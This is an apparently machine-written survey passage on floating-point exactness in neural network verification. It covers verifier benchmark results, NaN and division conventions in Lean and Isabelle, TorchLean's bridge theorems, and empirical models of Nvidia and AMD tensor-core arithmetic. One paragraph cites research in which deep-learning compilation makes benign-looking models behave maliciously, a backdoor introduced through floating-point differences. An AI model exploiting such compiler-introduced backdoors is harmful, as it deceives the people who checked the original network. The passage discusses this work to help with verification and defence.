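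In the fourth row, the exact denominator is halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up. This makes the quotient slightly too small, and it rounds down to 0.937499940395.... The exact function rises by about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ between the two inputs in the counterexample, while the program's result falls by 6.0 × 10⁻⁸.

A drop that small is usually harmless, but it matters when someone relies on the function never decreasing, for example by checking only the two ends of an interval and concluding that everything in between is fine.

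### Why multiplication overwhelms the solver

The SoftSign program contains only four rounded operations, while even a small network contains hundreds. A float32 number has 24 significant bits, one of them implicit. To multiply two of these numbers, a circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 products of single bits, adds them up and rounds the result. Floating-point addition is also more complicated than fixed-point addition because the circuit must first align the two numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* identifies this step as the crucial difference between the two kinds of arithmetic. *Searching input values hitting suspicious Intervals in programs with floating-point operations* (2015) mentions a verifier that needed thousands of variables for one equation. At that rate, a dense network with 170,000 weights would need hundreds of millions of variables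 before any simplification.

Beame (2017) notes in *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* that the formula for a multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits, but a SAT solver's running time grows exponentially. The solver fixes some bits, works out the consequences, and records a new rule when it reaches a contradiction. Because the middle bits of a product depend on almost all the input bits, contradictions tend to appear late, and each recorded rule excludes few cases.

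Better search strategies can't always fix this. In *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, Liew (2026) proved that any proof of (xy)z = x(yz) for n-bit integers that uses only the basic steps of these solvers must have size at least 2^(c(n/log n)^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0. He also reports that a modern solver did no better than a twenty-year-old one on multiplier problems from the 2025 SAT Competition.

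His theorem does not apply directly to a ReLU network, where one factor in every product is a known weight. This simplifies each multiplication, but a chain of layers is still difficult because each layer multiplies and adds the rounded results of the previous one.

### The NeuroCodeBench 2.0 test

To test how well the tools work in practice, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in plain C. The problems range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, including small controllers for a lunar lander and for aircraft flying in formation. The property to be verified holds in 450 problems and fails in the other 462.

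Such a test is only useful if the right answers are known. For functions of one float32 number, the researchers tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. They also built networks that encode a logic puzzle, with a violation exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and used puzzles they already knew to be solvable or unsolvable. For networks that correct errors in a string of signs, they computed the outputs for the lowest and highest inputs and relied on monotonicity to cover the inputs in between.

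Some answers are less certain than others. Half of the error-correcting networks use SoftSign, which is not monotone in float32, so the argument from the two extreme inputs is not a full proof. Another 331 problems come from the competition for neural network verifiers. The researchers replayed the known counterexamples on the C code and discarded two of 208 problems because no counterexample worked on the code. For the 125 competition problems labelled safe, they had to trust tools that assume real arithmetic.

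They then ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024, the annual software verification competition. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexample verdicts | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
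| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. They did best on single layers with two to ten values, where the average tool solved 42%. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems about trained controllers, and the other tools solved none.

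The results for ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that made no errors, show how small the limit is. Among networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, it proved safety only when the layers were four neurons wide, which means fewer than 80 parameters. For wider layers it sometimes found a counterexample but never completed a proof. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons. (Manino and colleagues are involved in developing ESBMC, but they tested the public version without changing it.)

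### False alarms and false proofs

CBMC gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones, but all 121 wrong answers were false alarms. It made no soundness errors of the kind that matters for safety, since every program it declared safe was labelled safe. Each alarm also comes with a complete set of input values, so a developer can run the program on them and see whether anything goes wrong. Manino and colleagues confirmed in this way that some of the alarms were false.

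For a safety case, PeSCo's ten errors are worse than CBMC's 121 because all ten were false proofs. Simply running the program does not expose a false proof, since one would have to find the input that the verifier missed. The errors were all on networks that encode logic puzzles, where PeSCo gave no correct verdicts.

Most of CBMC's false alarms come from how it models mathematical functions such as the exponential. It often lets a call to one of these functions return any float32 number, or any number in a plausible range. This allows runs that no real mathematical library would produce, and some of them violate the property. The model is cautious, but it is hard to call it simply wrong, because the C standard promises so little about these functions. This does not explain 24 of the false alarms, which concern the puzzle networks. Those networks use only ReLU, and replaying the counterexamples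 showed no violation.

The verifiers' own arithmetic can also contain bugs. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020), which describes ESBMC's floating-point encoding, reports floating-point errors in both CBMC and the solver MathSAT. The developers of those tools confirmed the errors.

### Supplying the mathematical functions

One remedy is to give the verifier the source code of the mathematical functions. Manino and colleagues tried this with two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL is compact and usually accurate to within a small error in the last digit. CORE-MATH correctly rounds the result of every function it provides, and its algorithms have formal proofs, but it often computes in float64 before rounding to float32, which gives the solver more bits to handle.

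| Verifier | Without library code, correct / wrong | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |

For CBMC and Pinaka, MUSL removed most of the false alarms and few of the correct answers. It did not help them solve many more problems, because the library code is a long chain of multiplications and additions. PeSCo attempted more problems with MUSL but did worse, producing 27 false proofs.

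### Progress since 2018

In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) published the first version of the benchmark, with 32 networks and 607 properties. SV-COMP adopted it for 2024, and developers could run their tools on it before the contest. This quickly led to repairs, and several developers told the researchers that they had fixed a large share of their tools' wrong answers.

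ESBMC's history shows why a rising number of solved problems can mislead. On the 912 problems of the newer benchmark, its 2023 version gives 436 correct answers, far more than any later version, but also 295 wrong ones, including 210 false proofs. The developers traced the sharp rise in proofs to a bug in the implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops. They had not noticed the bug until the first benchmark exposed it. The 2024 version gives 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The 2025 version gives 231 correct answers and ten false proofs, and the 2026 version gives 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

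NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the competition in 2026. Some verifiers improved afterwards, though less than after the first version. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) places the networks in a category with seven other sets of floating-point programs, so the official scores do not measure performance on the networks alone. In SV-COMP's (2026) results for this category, a version of ESBMC came first with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points. PeSCo scored 547. CBMC scored −785, because verifiers lose points for wrong answers. No active team supported the PeSCo or CBMC entries, so their scores may not reflect current development.

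### Rounding in mixed-integer solvers

MIPVerify and similar tools avoid bit-blasting by describing the network with inequalities. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the usual description of a ReLU neuron. Let z be the neuron's value before ReLU, y its value afterwards, and l and u limits with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive. A variable s, which can only be 0 or 1, selects the case:

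y ≥ 0, y ≤ u · s, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l · (1 − s)

If s is 1, the last two inequalities force y to equal z. If s is 0, the first two force y to be zero. All other variables are real numbers, so the description contains no rounding.

One could add it. For a fixed-point result with k bits after the binary point, rounding a real value v to the nearest step means choosing an integer m with

|m · 2⁻ᵏ − v| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹,

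plus a rule for ties. Floating point also needs variables that select the exponent, because the step size depends on it. Every rounded operation would then add at least one integer variable, whereas the usual description needs only one for each neuron whose sign can change. The solver would also have to be more precise than the rounding it describes. Commercial solvers commonly tolerate violations of about 10⁻⁶, while a float32 rounding error near 1 is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing each exact rounding rule with an error limit makes the problem easier but gives up exactness, and at that point a deviation bound like Murray's is cheaper.

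### From the source code to the machine

A verifier's proof that a network's C code is safe applies to the meaning the verifier gives the code, and the C standard leaves much of that meaning open. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, write that a clear formal semantics for C is "painfully missing".

The international standard for floating point, IEEE 754, requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. It only recommends that languages provide functions such as the exponential and the sine. The 1999 version of the C standard, C99, leaves the accuracy of both the four basic operations and the mathematical functions to the implementation. The latest version, C23, is intended to bring the mathematical library into line with IEEE 754. A proof that assumes correctly rounded functions may not hold on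 a device whose library conforms to C99 but rounds differently.

The compiler can also change the result. If the chip has a fused multiply-add, C compilers may use it for an expression such as a · b − c, which then rounds once instead of twice. As a result, a · b − a · b can differ from zero. For example, if a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² in float32, the exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹. If the compiler rounds one product and computes the other inside the fused operation, the difference is 2⁻²⁴. A verifier that rounds both products would prove that the difference is always zero for numbers like these. For other values the difference is negative, and a program that takes its square root gets NaN.

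Many compilers also offer "fast-math" options, which let them reorder sums and assume that NaN and infinity never occur. Under that assumption, a compiler may delete a safeguard that checks for NaN. A proof about the source code then no longer covers the compiled program.

Deep-learning compilers translate a network directly into fast code for a particular chip, often merging layers and rearranging calculations. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) found that the resulting floating-point differences can break the equivalence between the original and the compiled network. Its experiments include models that look benign before compilation and behave maliciously afterwards. As with the altered digit classifiers, checking the original network does not reveal the problem, so the compiled network itself has to be checked.

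A verified compiler, such as the CakeML compiler used for the robot's guard, comes with a proof that the machine code does what the source code specifies. For C, such a proof would rule out unwanted fusing and reordering of operations, as long as the compiler and the verifier use the same semantics. Users would still have to trust the chip, any mathematical library that the proof leaves out, and the translation from the trained network to C. An aviation project addresses the translation by extracting C code from verified operator definitions. The semantics would also have to specify how each operation rounds, because a compiler proved correct against C99 alone could still change the last digits of every sum.

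## Infinities, invalid results and division by zero in a proof assistant

A compiler and a verifier that use the same rounding rules can still differ in how they handle operations with no ordinary result, such as 0/0 or an exponential too large for the number format. A proof assistant accepts division only if its definition covers these cases. Designers can define the results in several ways, and a theorem that holds under one definition can fail for a program that follows another.

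### Five ways to treat 0/0

| Treatment | Example | What happens with 0/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Dafny | The verifier rejects the program unless it can prove that the divisor is not zero |
| Special value | IEEE 754 floating point | The result is NaN |
| Exception | Python, or the failed conversion on Ariane 5 | The program stops unless it handles the error |
| Undefined | Integer division in C | The standard permits any behaviour |
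| Conventional value | Real numbers in Lean | The result is 0 |

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language. A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Lean's mathematical library sets x/0 = 0 for real numbers. This causes no contradiction, because the rule (x/y) · y = x still requires y to be nonzero. It is also convenient, because rules such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c then hold even when c is zero. Lean's floating-point numbers instead give an infinity for division by zero and NaN for other undefined operations, according to the Lean language reference.

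Suppose a car is at distance p from the car in front and closes the gap at speed v, which is never negative. Its controller brakes if the time to collision is under three seconds:

brake if p/v < 3.

In Lean, one can prove over the real numbers that the car brakes whenever the gap p is zero. If p = 0, then p/v = 0 for every v, including v = 0, because Lean defines division by zero as zero, and 0 is less than 3. But when p and v are both zero, a floating-point program computes 0/0 = NaN. The comparison NaN < 3 is false, so the car does not brake. The proof is correct, but for this input it relies on a convention that floating-point arithmetic does not follow. A precondition that v is nonzero would have shown that the theorem does not cover this case.

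A proof assistant can still describe floating-point division correctly if the definition handles the special cases first. Yu (2025), in *A Formal Model of IEEE Floating Point Arithmetic*, does this in the proof assistant Isabelle, whose real division also returns 0 for a zero divisor. The definition works through these cases in order:

1. If either input is NaN, or the division is 0/0 or ∞/∞, return NaN.
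2. If the first input is infinite or the second is zero, return an infinity with the appropriate sign.
3. If the second input is infinite, return a zero with the appropriate sign.
4. Otherwise, divide the two real values and round.

Real division comes in only at the last step, where the divisor cannot be zero.

The function that converts floating-point numbers to real numbers can reintroduce conventional values. Yu's version applies the formula for ordinary numbers to every bit pattern, so it maps the float32 infinity to 2¹²⁸ and every NaN to a number of size between 2¹²⁸ and 2¹²⁹. The statement "the output's real value is below 10³⁹" is therefore true of every float32 output, including infinity and NaN. Theorems that use this function to compare two numbers include the assumption that both are finite, which avoids the problem.

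### Softmax on the scores 89 and 0

Softmax can overflow in float32 even at a score of 89, because e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸ and the largest float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Subtracting the largest score from every score first prevents this. The table compares softmax with and without the subtraction for the scores 89 and 0.

| Step | Naive formula | After subtracting the maximum |
|---|---|---|
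| Scores | 89 and 0 | 0 and −89 |
| Exponentials | ∞ and 1 | 1 and 2.2 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Sum | ∞ | 1 |
| Probabilities | NaN and 0 | 1 and 2.2 × 10⁻³⁹ |

A proof assistant will accept a proof that the two formulas are equal over the real numbers, but a developer who relied on that theorem to replace the second formula with the first would introduce a NaN.

The second formula's result depends on the machine, because 2.2 × 10⁻³⁹ is subnormal and some machines replace subnormals with zero. The difference is negligible in the probability itself, but it matters in a program that computes the entropy of the two probabilities, which multiplies each by its logarithm. The second product is about −2 × 10⁻³⁷ on a machine that keeps subnormals, but on one that flushes them to zero it is 0 · (−∞), which is NaN.

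### Safety checks and NaN

A later check written as "stop if x exceeds the limit" does not catch the NaN, because NaN is neither greater than, less than nor equal to any number. In Yu's model, a comparison has four possible outcomes, and any comparison with NaN gives "unordered". The condition x > limit is true only if the outcome is "greater", so a NaN passes the check and the program continues.

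The check works if it is rewritten so that the controller continues only if x ≤ limit. For real numbers the two versions are equivalent, so a proof about them gives no reason to prefer either. VeriPhy's guard for the corridor robot follows the safer pattern, because it uses the fallback unless the monitor is definitely true.

NaN is not equal to itself, so the standard library of Why3, a program-verification platform, distinguishes equality of floats from logical equality. Familiar algebraic identities also need extra conditions. In the Lean library fp.lean, opencompl proves that a · 1 = a for an 8-bit format, provided a is not NaN.

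A NaN can also disappear before any check sees it. Over the reals, all four expressions below compute ReLU.

| Expression | Result when x is NaN |
|---|---|
| fmax(x, 0) in C | 0 |
| maximum(x, 0) in NumPy or PyTorch | NaN |
| "if x > 0 then x, else 0" | 0 |
| "if x < 0 then 0, else x" | NaN |

A network whose ReLU returns 0 here can produce a plausible output from an invalid intermediate result.

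Similar differences affect argmax, the step that picks the label with the highest score. For the scores 0 and 89, the naive softmax returns 0 and NaN. A simple loop that starts with the first label and switches only if it finds a greater value wrongly keeps the first label. NumPy's argmax treats NaN as the maximum and returns the second label, which is correct only because the score that overflowed was also the largest. For the scores 89 and 95, both results are NaN, and NumPy wrongly returns the first label.

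### One graph for running and proving

To state a theorem about such a program, we must choose a kind of number and a rule for every special case. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a Lean framework that makes these choices explicit. Users write a network much as they would in PyTorch, and TorchLean represents it as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix product or ReLU, and records which earlier nodes supply its inputs and the shape of its output.

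TorchLean can evaluate the same graph with real numbers, rounded real numbers, float32 bit patterns or intervals. Training, execution and proofs can therefore all refer to that graph, whereas most verifiers read a translated ONNX file. George and colleagues have proved that translating a program into a graph preserves its result, but so far only for a restricted class of programs. Results here include errors, such as mismatched array shapes, so the theorem also covers programs that fail.

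TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* distinguishes four readings of an expression as simple as a + b:

| Level | Meaning of a + b | What Lean can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | The exact sum | Ideal properties of the network, including that its gradients are correct |
| Rounded reals (FP32) | The exact sum, rounded to float32 precision | Limits on rounding error in finite runs |
| Bit patterns (IEEE32Exec) | 32 bits, possibly an infinity or NaN | The exact result, including special cases |
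| Native execution | Whatever the processor or GPU returns | Nothing without an assumption about the machine |

IEEE32Exec is a Lean program that performs float32 arithmetic (binary32 in IEEE 754). As TorchLean's *Executable IEEE-754 binary32 (IEEE32Exec)* explains, it decodes finite inputs to exact values, adds or multiplies them without error, and rounds the result once. Results that are too large become infinite, and the smallest positive subnormal is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. When both inputs are NaN, the IEEE standard does not specify which NaN's bits the result carries, so IEEE32Exec uses a fixed rule to make every run reproducible.

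Proofs about rounding error would be cumbersome if every step had to consider all these cases. FP32 is simpler because its values are ordinary real numbers, rounded after each operation, with no infinities or NaN.

### The bridge from bits to real numbers

Bridge theorems connect the two float32 models. For addition, the theorem in TorchLean's *BridgeFP32* has the form

real(x ⊕ y) = round(real(x) + real(y)), if x, y and the result are finite.

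Here ⊕ is addition on bit patterns, and "real" maps a bit pattern to the real number it represents. If x is 2²⁴ and y is 1, both sides of the equation equal 2²⁴. Similar theorems cover subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, fused multiply-add, minimum and maximum.

A second set of theorems, in TorchLean's *BridgeFP32Total*, does not require the result to be finite. These theorems use a reading that returns either "some r", where r is a real number, or "none". For addition, it returns "some" with the rounded sum if the result is finite, and "none" if the result is infinite or NaN. For the naive softmax on 89 and 0, the first output reads as "none", so it can't be mistaken for a number below 10³⁹.

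This reading gives the same answer for both infinities and NaN. Where the difference matters, TorchLean's *BridgeERealTotal* provides another reading that distinguishes +∞ from −∞ and returns "none" only for NaN. A third always returns a value, which is convenient in some proofs but brings back the risk of a conventional value. TorchLean's *Total EReal semantics helpers for IEEE32Exec* warns users to read its theorems as if they excluded NaN.

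Reading floating-point numbers as real numbers loses some information even when they are finite. IEEE 754 has a positive and a negative zero, and both become the real number 0, but dividing 1 by them gives +∞ and −∞ respectively.

The bridge applies to a whole expression only if every intermediate result is finite, and a finite output does not guarantee that. With x = 10²⁰, the float32 program 1/(x · x) overflows to infinity and then returns 0. The exact answer is 10⁻⁴⁰, which float32 could have represented as a subnormal. Overflow checks like those in Murray's certifier can establish that all intermediate results are finite for a region of inputs.

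The bridge also does not cover softmax, because it does not cover the exponential. FP32 defines the exponential as the exact function followed by rounding. IEEE32Exec uses a fixed approximation, with no claim that it rounds correctly or matches any particular library. A proof about softmax in FP32 therefore does not automatically apply to softmax as executed in IEEE32Exec.

Within these limits, a safety property carries over to the rounded network if its margin exceeds a deviation bound, as in Murray's certifier. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* lists Lean theorems that give such bounds for single linear layers and two kinds of small network. TorchLean's theorems about sums apply to a specified order of addition, whereas Murray's counting argument covers every order.

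### What the experiments show

The experiments in George and colleagues' paper use small networks to test whether the parts work together. A linear classifier of 8 × 8 digit images labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified 318 of the 360 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each input value. Checking one image took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

On 30 harder problems about MNIST networks, interval bounds computed in Lean proved none safe, and CROWN's tighter linear bounds proved six. An external optimiser found bounds that would prove 13, but those count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

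For these 30 problems, the checker ran in native float64 to save time. Lean's proof-checking kernel cannot inspect native floating-point operations, which may round in the wrong direction. George and colleagues distinguish "proved", meaning that Lean has accepted a theorem, from "checked", meaning that a program written in Lean has accepted some data. The six results are checked and are good evidence, but they depend on the same kind of unverified arithmetic as an ordinary verifier.

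The controller experiment shows how much exact float32 semantics can slow a computation. Its second stage searches for states in which a neural controller violates a stability condition, so that further training can remove the violations. With ten candidate states and one search step, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean with IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. PyTorch classified nine candidates as violations and TorchLean classified seven, and the paper does not explain the difference.

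TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.1869 on the violation measure over a small region. Because this bound is positive, it does not rule out violations there. The paper gives a general theorem pattern for proving a controller stable from such bounds, but this experiment does not prove the controller safe.

### Where trust begins

That speed is impractical for large networks, so TorchLean also supports native arithmetic and GPUs. To apply a theorem about IEEE32Exec to a native run, a user has to assume that the machine's operations return the same bits as IEEE32Exec. TorchLean names this assumption and requires it as an explicit hypothesis. TorchLean's *BugZoo* explains that Lean cannot prove it because native operations are opaque to the kernel.

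The assumption can be false on ordinary hardware. A subnormal is a finite number, so a machine that flushes the softmax result of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁹ to zero does not match IEEE32Exec. The paper's sketch of the assumption also requires ReLU to agree for every input. TorchLean's maximum returns NaN when an input is NaN, so a library whose ReLU turns NaN into 0 violates the assumption too. In either case, the theorem remains valid but gives no guarantee, because its hypothesis fails.

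Testing can only partly replace a proof here. A float32 square root takes one input, so a developer can test all 4.3 billion possible values. Addition takes two inputs, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to test exhaustively.

GPU code needs further assumptions. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* lists, among other things, the order of summation, the memory layout, the compiler, the driver, the hardware, and Nvidia's closed libraries for matrix products and Fourier transforms. TorchLean compares its GPU code with reference versions on test cases but does not treat a passed test as a proof.

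TorchLean includes a theorem that its operator for FlashAttention, a fast GPU method for the attention step in language models, equals ordinary attention. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the paper's outline defines the operator as ordinary attention and ignores the settings that control how the GPU splits up the work. The equality therefore follows immediately from the definition, and the theorem does not cover rounding or any particular GPU program. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project has since added a bound on the rounding error of the softmax method that FlashAttention uses.

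That page also describes a tool that imports PyTorch models into TorchLean. The tool checks that the imported graph is well formed but does not prove that the graph matches the Python program, so the implementation gap remains for imported models. Certificates from outside programs also need more than the checker's acceptance. A guarantee requires a theorem that the checker is sound, and a Lean proof also requires the kernel to confirm the acceptance.

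### Older models and new formats

TorchLean's rounded-real model follows Flocq, a library for the proof assistant Rocq that Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond presented in 2011. Flocq separates the number format from the rounding rule, so one theorem about rounding error can apply to many formats. FloatSpec is an effort to bring Flocq to Lean.

Yu's Isabelle model, which derives from an earlier one in the proof assistant HOL Light, works with any number of exponent and fraction bits and defines five rounding modes. TorchLean's bridge theorems cover only float32 with rounding to nearest. The older libraries specify arithmetic more generally, but TorchLean adds the network graph and explicit assumptions about native code.

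New number formats for AI chips will need new models because some handle these special cases differently from IEEE 754. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) formalised an upcoming standard, IEEE P3109, in Lean. The standard's formats can have as little as one bit of precision, and it allows random rounding and saturation, which replaces a result that is too large with the largest finite value.

Saturation prevents some NaNs but can hide the overflow that would have caused them. If float32 saturated, a naive softmax on the scores 89 and 95 would replace both exponentials, and their sum, with the largest finite number. Both probabilities would then be 1, although the correct values are about 0.0025 and 0.9975, and a check for NaN or infinity would miss the error.

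## Graphics processors whose arithmetic is undocumented

The floating-point models in Lean and Isabelle describe one operation at a time, each with its own rounding. But on a graphics processor, most of a neural network's arithmetic runs on matrix units (Nvidia's tensor cores and AMD's matrix cores), which add many products at once. Neither company has published the exact rules for this addition.

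A matrix unit takes three small matrices A, B and C and computes A · B + C. Each entry of the result is a dot product plus a starting value:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

The factors are usually in a short format such as float16, while c and d are usually in float32. Any product of two float16 numbers fits into float32 exactly, so the multiplications cause no rounding error and only the sum is uncertain. Nvidia's manual for PTX, its portable instruction language, has one sentence about this: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified."

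Rounding after every addition would take a lot of circuitry, so most of these units use a shortcut:

1. Multiply the pairs exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. Shift every other term to the right until it lines up with that exponent, and drop the bits that fall off the end.
4. Add the shifted terms as if they were integers.
5. Convert the total to the output format.

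The result depends on how many bits the unit keeps in the third step. Suppose c is 1 and there are four products of 2⁻²⁴, so that the exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²². A unit that keeps 24 bits has one bit before the binary point and 23 after it, so the smallest value it can add to the 1 is 2⁻²³. It drops all four products and returns 1. A unit that keeps 25 bits loses nothing and returns 1 + 2⁻²². With ordinary float32 additions, a programmer could get the right answer by adding the small terms first, but changing the order does not help on the 24-bit unit.

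### Finding the rules with a solver

Both kinds of unit exist. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, worked out the rules for three generations of Nvidia chips: Volta, Turing and Ampere. They used an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with theories such as floating-point arithmetic, and went through these steps for each open question:

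1. Write two candidate behaviours as formulas, for example "the unit rounds each product to float16" and "the unit keeps each product exact".
2. Ask the solver for inputs on which the two formulas give different results.
3. Run those inputs on the chip.
4. Discard the candidate that disagrees with the chip.

If the solver proves that no such inputs exist, the two candidates behave identically and no test is needed to choose between them. Earlier researchers designed their test inputs by hand and had to start again with each new generation of processors. Here, the faster of two solvers answered most questions in under a second. The solvers' built-in floating-point addition always adjusts and rounds its result, which the chip doesn't do between terms, so Valpey and colleagues wrote their own adder from bit operations.

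Volta and Turing turned out to behave identically. Both keep 24 bits when they align the terms and add four products at a time, while Ampere keeps 25 bits and adds eight.

The solver's tests also showed that Volta truncates, rather than rounding towards zero as Fasi and colleagues had concluded in 2021. For 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, rounding towards zero gives 2 − 2⁻²³, the largest float32 number that does not exceed the exact value. Volta and Turing return 2, because the small term loses all its bits during alignment and the unit subtracts zero. The two rules differ only when terms have opposite signs, so the difference is easy to miss with hand-made tests.

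Another correction concerned the size of the adder. Each of Volta's five aligned terms is less than 2, so their sum can come close to 10, and the adder needs three extra bits on the left to hold it. Fasi and colleagues had found only inputs that needed two. The solver took just over a minute to find inputs that needed three, and the chip added them correctly. The solver also proved that a fourth extra bit would make no difference. Ampere adds nine terms and should need four extra bits, but neither solver could find a test for this within six hours.

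The PTX instruction mma.m8n8k4 used to run on the tensor cores, but on Ampere it becomes a series of fused multiply-adds on the slower ordinary cores, which round differently. If a program file contains no machine code for the installed chip, the driver translates the PTX instructions when the program runs. The arithmetic can therefore change between chip generations without anyone editing or recompiling the program.

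### A more accurate algorithm that can be less accurate

A solver can use a formal model of a chip to check claims about software that uses the chip. Valpey and colleagues did this for two algorithms that multiply float32 matrices on float16 hardware. Both algorithms split each number into a float16 part and a remainder, multiply the parts separately and add the results. Markidis and colleagues published the first in 2018. Ootomo and Yokota published the second in 2022. They moved the final addition out of the tensor core so that it rounds to nearest, and measured smaller errors.

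The solver took less than five minutes to find inputs for which the newer algorithm is less accurate than the older one. These inputs essentially add three terms of 2⁻²⁴ to 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which should give 1 + 2⁻²³. The largest term is just below 1, so its exponent is one lower than that of 1, and the aligned terms keep their bits down to 2⁻²⁴. The older algorithm adds all the terms inside the unit and gets the right answer. The newer one takes the sum out of the unit when it has reached 1 + 2⁻²⁴, which float32 cannot represent, so the unit truncates it to 1. Adding the last 2⁻²⁴ outside the unit gives a tie, which rounds to 1.

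On typical matrices the newer algorithm is still the more accurate of the two, as its designers had measured.

### What random tests found

A targeted test can only detect a feature that somebody has thought of. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2026) therefore checked their first model, built from targeted tests, against the chip on large numbers of random inputs and studied every mismatch until they could explain it. They did this for eleven Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 (Volta) to the B200 (Blackwell).

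The random inputs exposed a feature that Valpey and colleagues' model lacks. On the V100, the sum 2.25 + 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²³ depends on which factors produced the 2.25. The result is 2.25 + 2⁻²² if they were 1.5 · 1.5, but 2.25 if they were 1 · 2.25. The unit gets a product's exponent by adding the exponents of its factors. Since 1.5 has exponent 0, the unit gives 1.5 · 1.5 exponent 0, although 2.25 normally has exponent 1. With the lower exponent, the other terms keep one more bit. A correct semantics must therefore take the factors as inputs, because their products do not determine the result.

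This affects ordinary inputs too. For random float16 inputs between −128 and 128, a model built only from targeted tests disagreed with the V100 on 22.5% of dot products and with the A100 (Ampere) on 15.5%. The refined models matched the hardware on all of them. A GitHub user's report of mismatches for extremely small numbers led to the further discovery that the A100 never aligns terms to an exponent below −132.

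On the H100 (Hopper), the result for a given number format can also depend on the instruction. One instruction for 8-bit floats converts them to float16 and uses the float16 hardware, which keeps 25 bits after the binary point. Another uses hardware built for 8-bit floats, which keeps only 13. According to the models, 1 + 2⁻¹⁴ is exact with the first instruction and comes out as 1 with the second. The B200's hardware for 8-bit floats keeps 25 bits.

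In the final round, the models matched the chips bit for bit on ten million random inputs for most combinations of format and number range, and on special cases such as infinities and NaN. They do not cover the 4-bit and 6-bit formats of the Blackwell chips. They also describe only single instructions and not how Nvidia's library performs a large matrix multiplication, because the library chooses among several algorithms depending on the matrices. Float64 needs no special model because the tensor cores handle it with ordinary fused multiply-adds, one after another.

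### Three AMD generations, three designs

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) applied the same method to AMD's processors. The MI100 adds its products exactly and rounds once. Its successors, the MI210 and MI250, add in pairs, round after every addition and replace subnormal numbers with zero. The MI300 keeps subnormals and aligns its products much as Nvidia's units do, but adds c in a separate step.

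The table applies the models to a sum of four products with float16 factors, where one product is 1, the other three are each 2⁻²⁴, and c is zero. The exact sum is halfway between the float32 numbers 1 + 2⁻²³ and 1 + 2⁻²².

| Chip | How it adds the products | Final rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 at once, 23 bits after the point | Truncates | 1 |
| A100 | 8 at once, 24 bits after the point | Truncates | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
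| H100, B200 | 16 at once, 25 bits after the point | Truncates | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| MI100 | 4 at once, exactly | To nearest | 1 + 2⁻²² |
| MI210, MI250 | In pairs, rounding each time | To nearest | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| MI300 | 8 at once, 24 bits after the point | To nearest | 1 + 2⁻²² |

The MI300 also treats positive and negative numbers differently. When it shifts c to line up with the products, it rounds down, which moves negative numbers away from zero. With a product of 1 and c = 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, the result is 1. If both signs change, the result is −(1 + 2⁻²³). A proof that relies on the sign symmetry of a network without biases would be wrong on this chip.

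The models for the older AMD chips matched the hardware on every random test from the start, but the MI300 model needed four rounds of correction. Khattak and colleagues had no access to the next generation, CDNA 4.

### Repeating a GPU's work on a CPU

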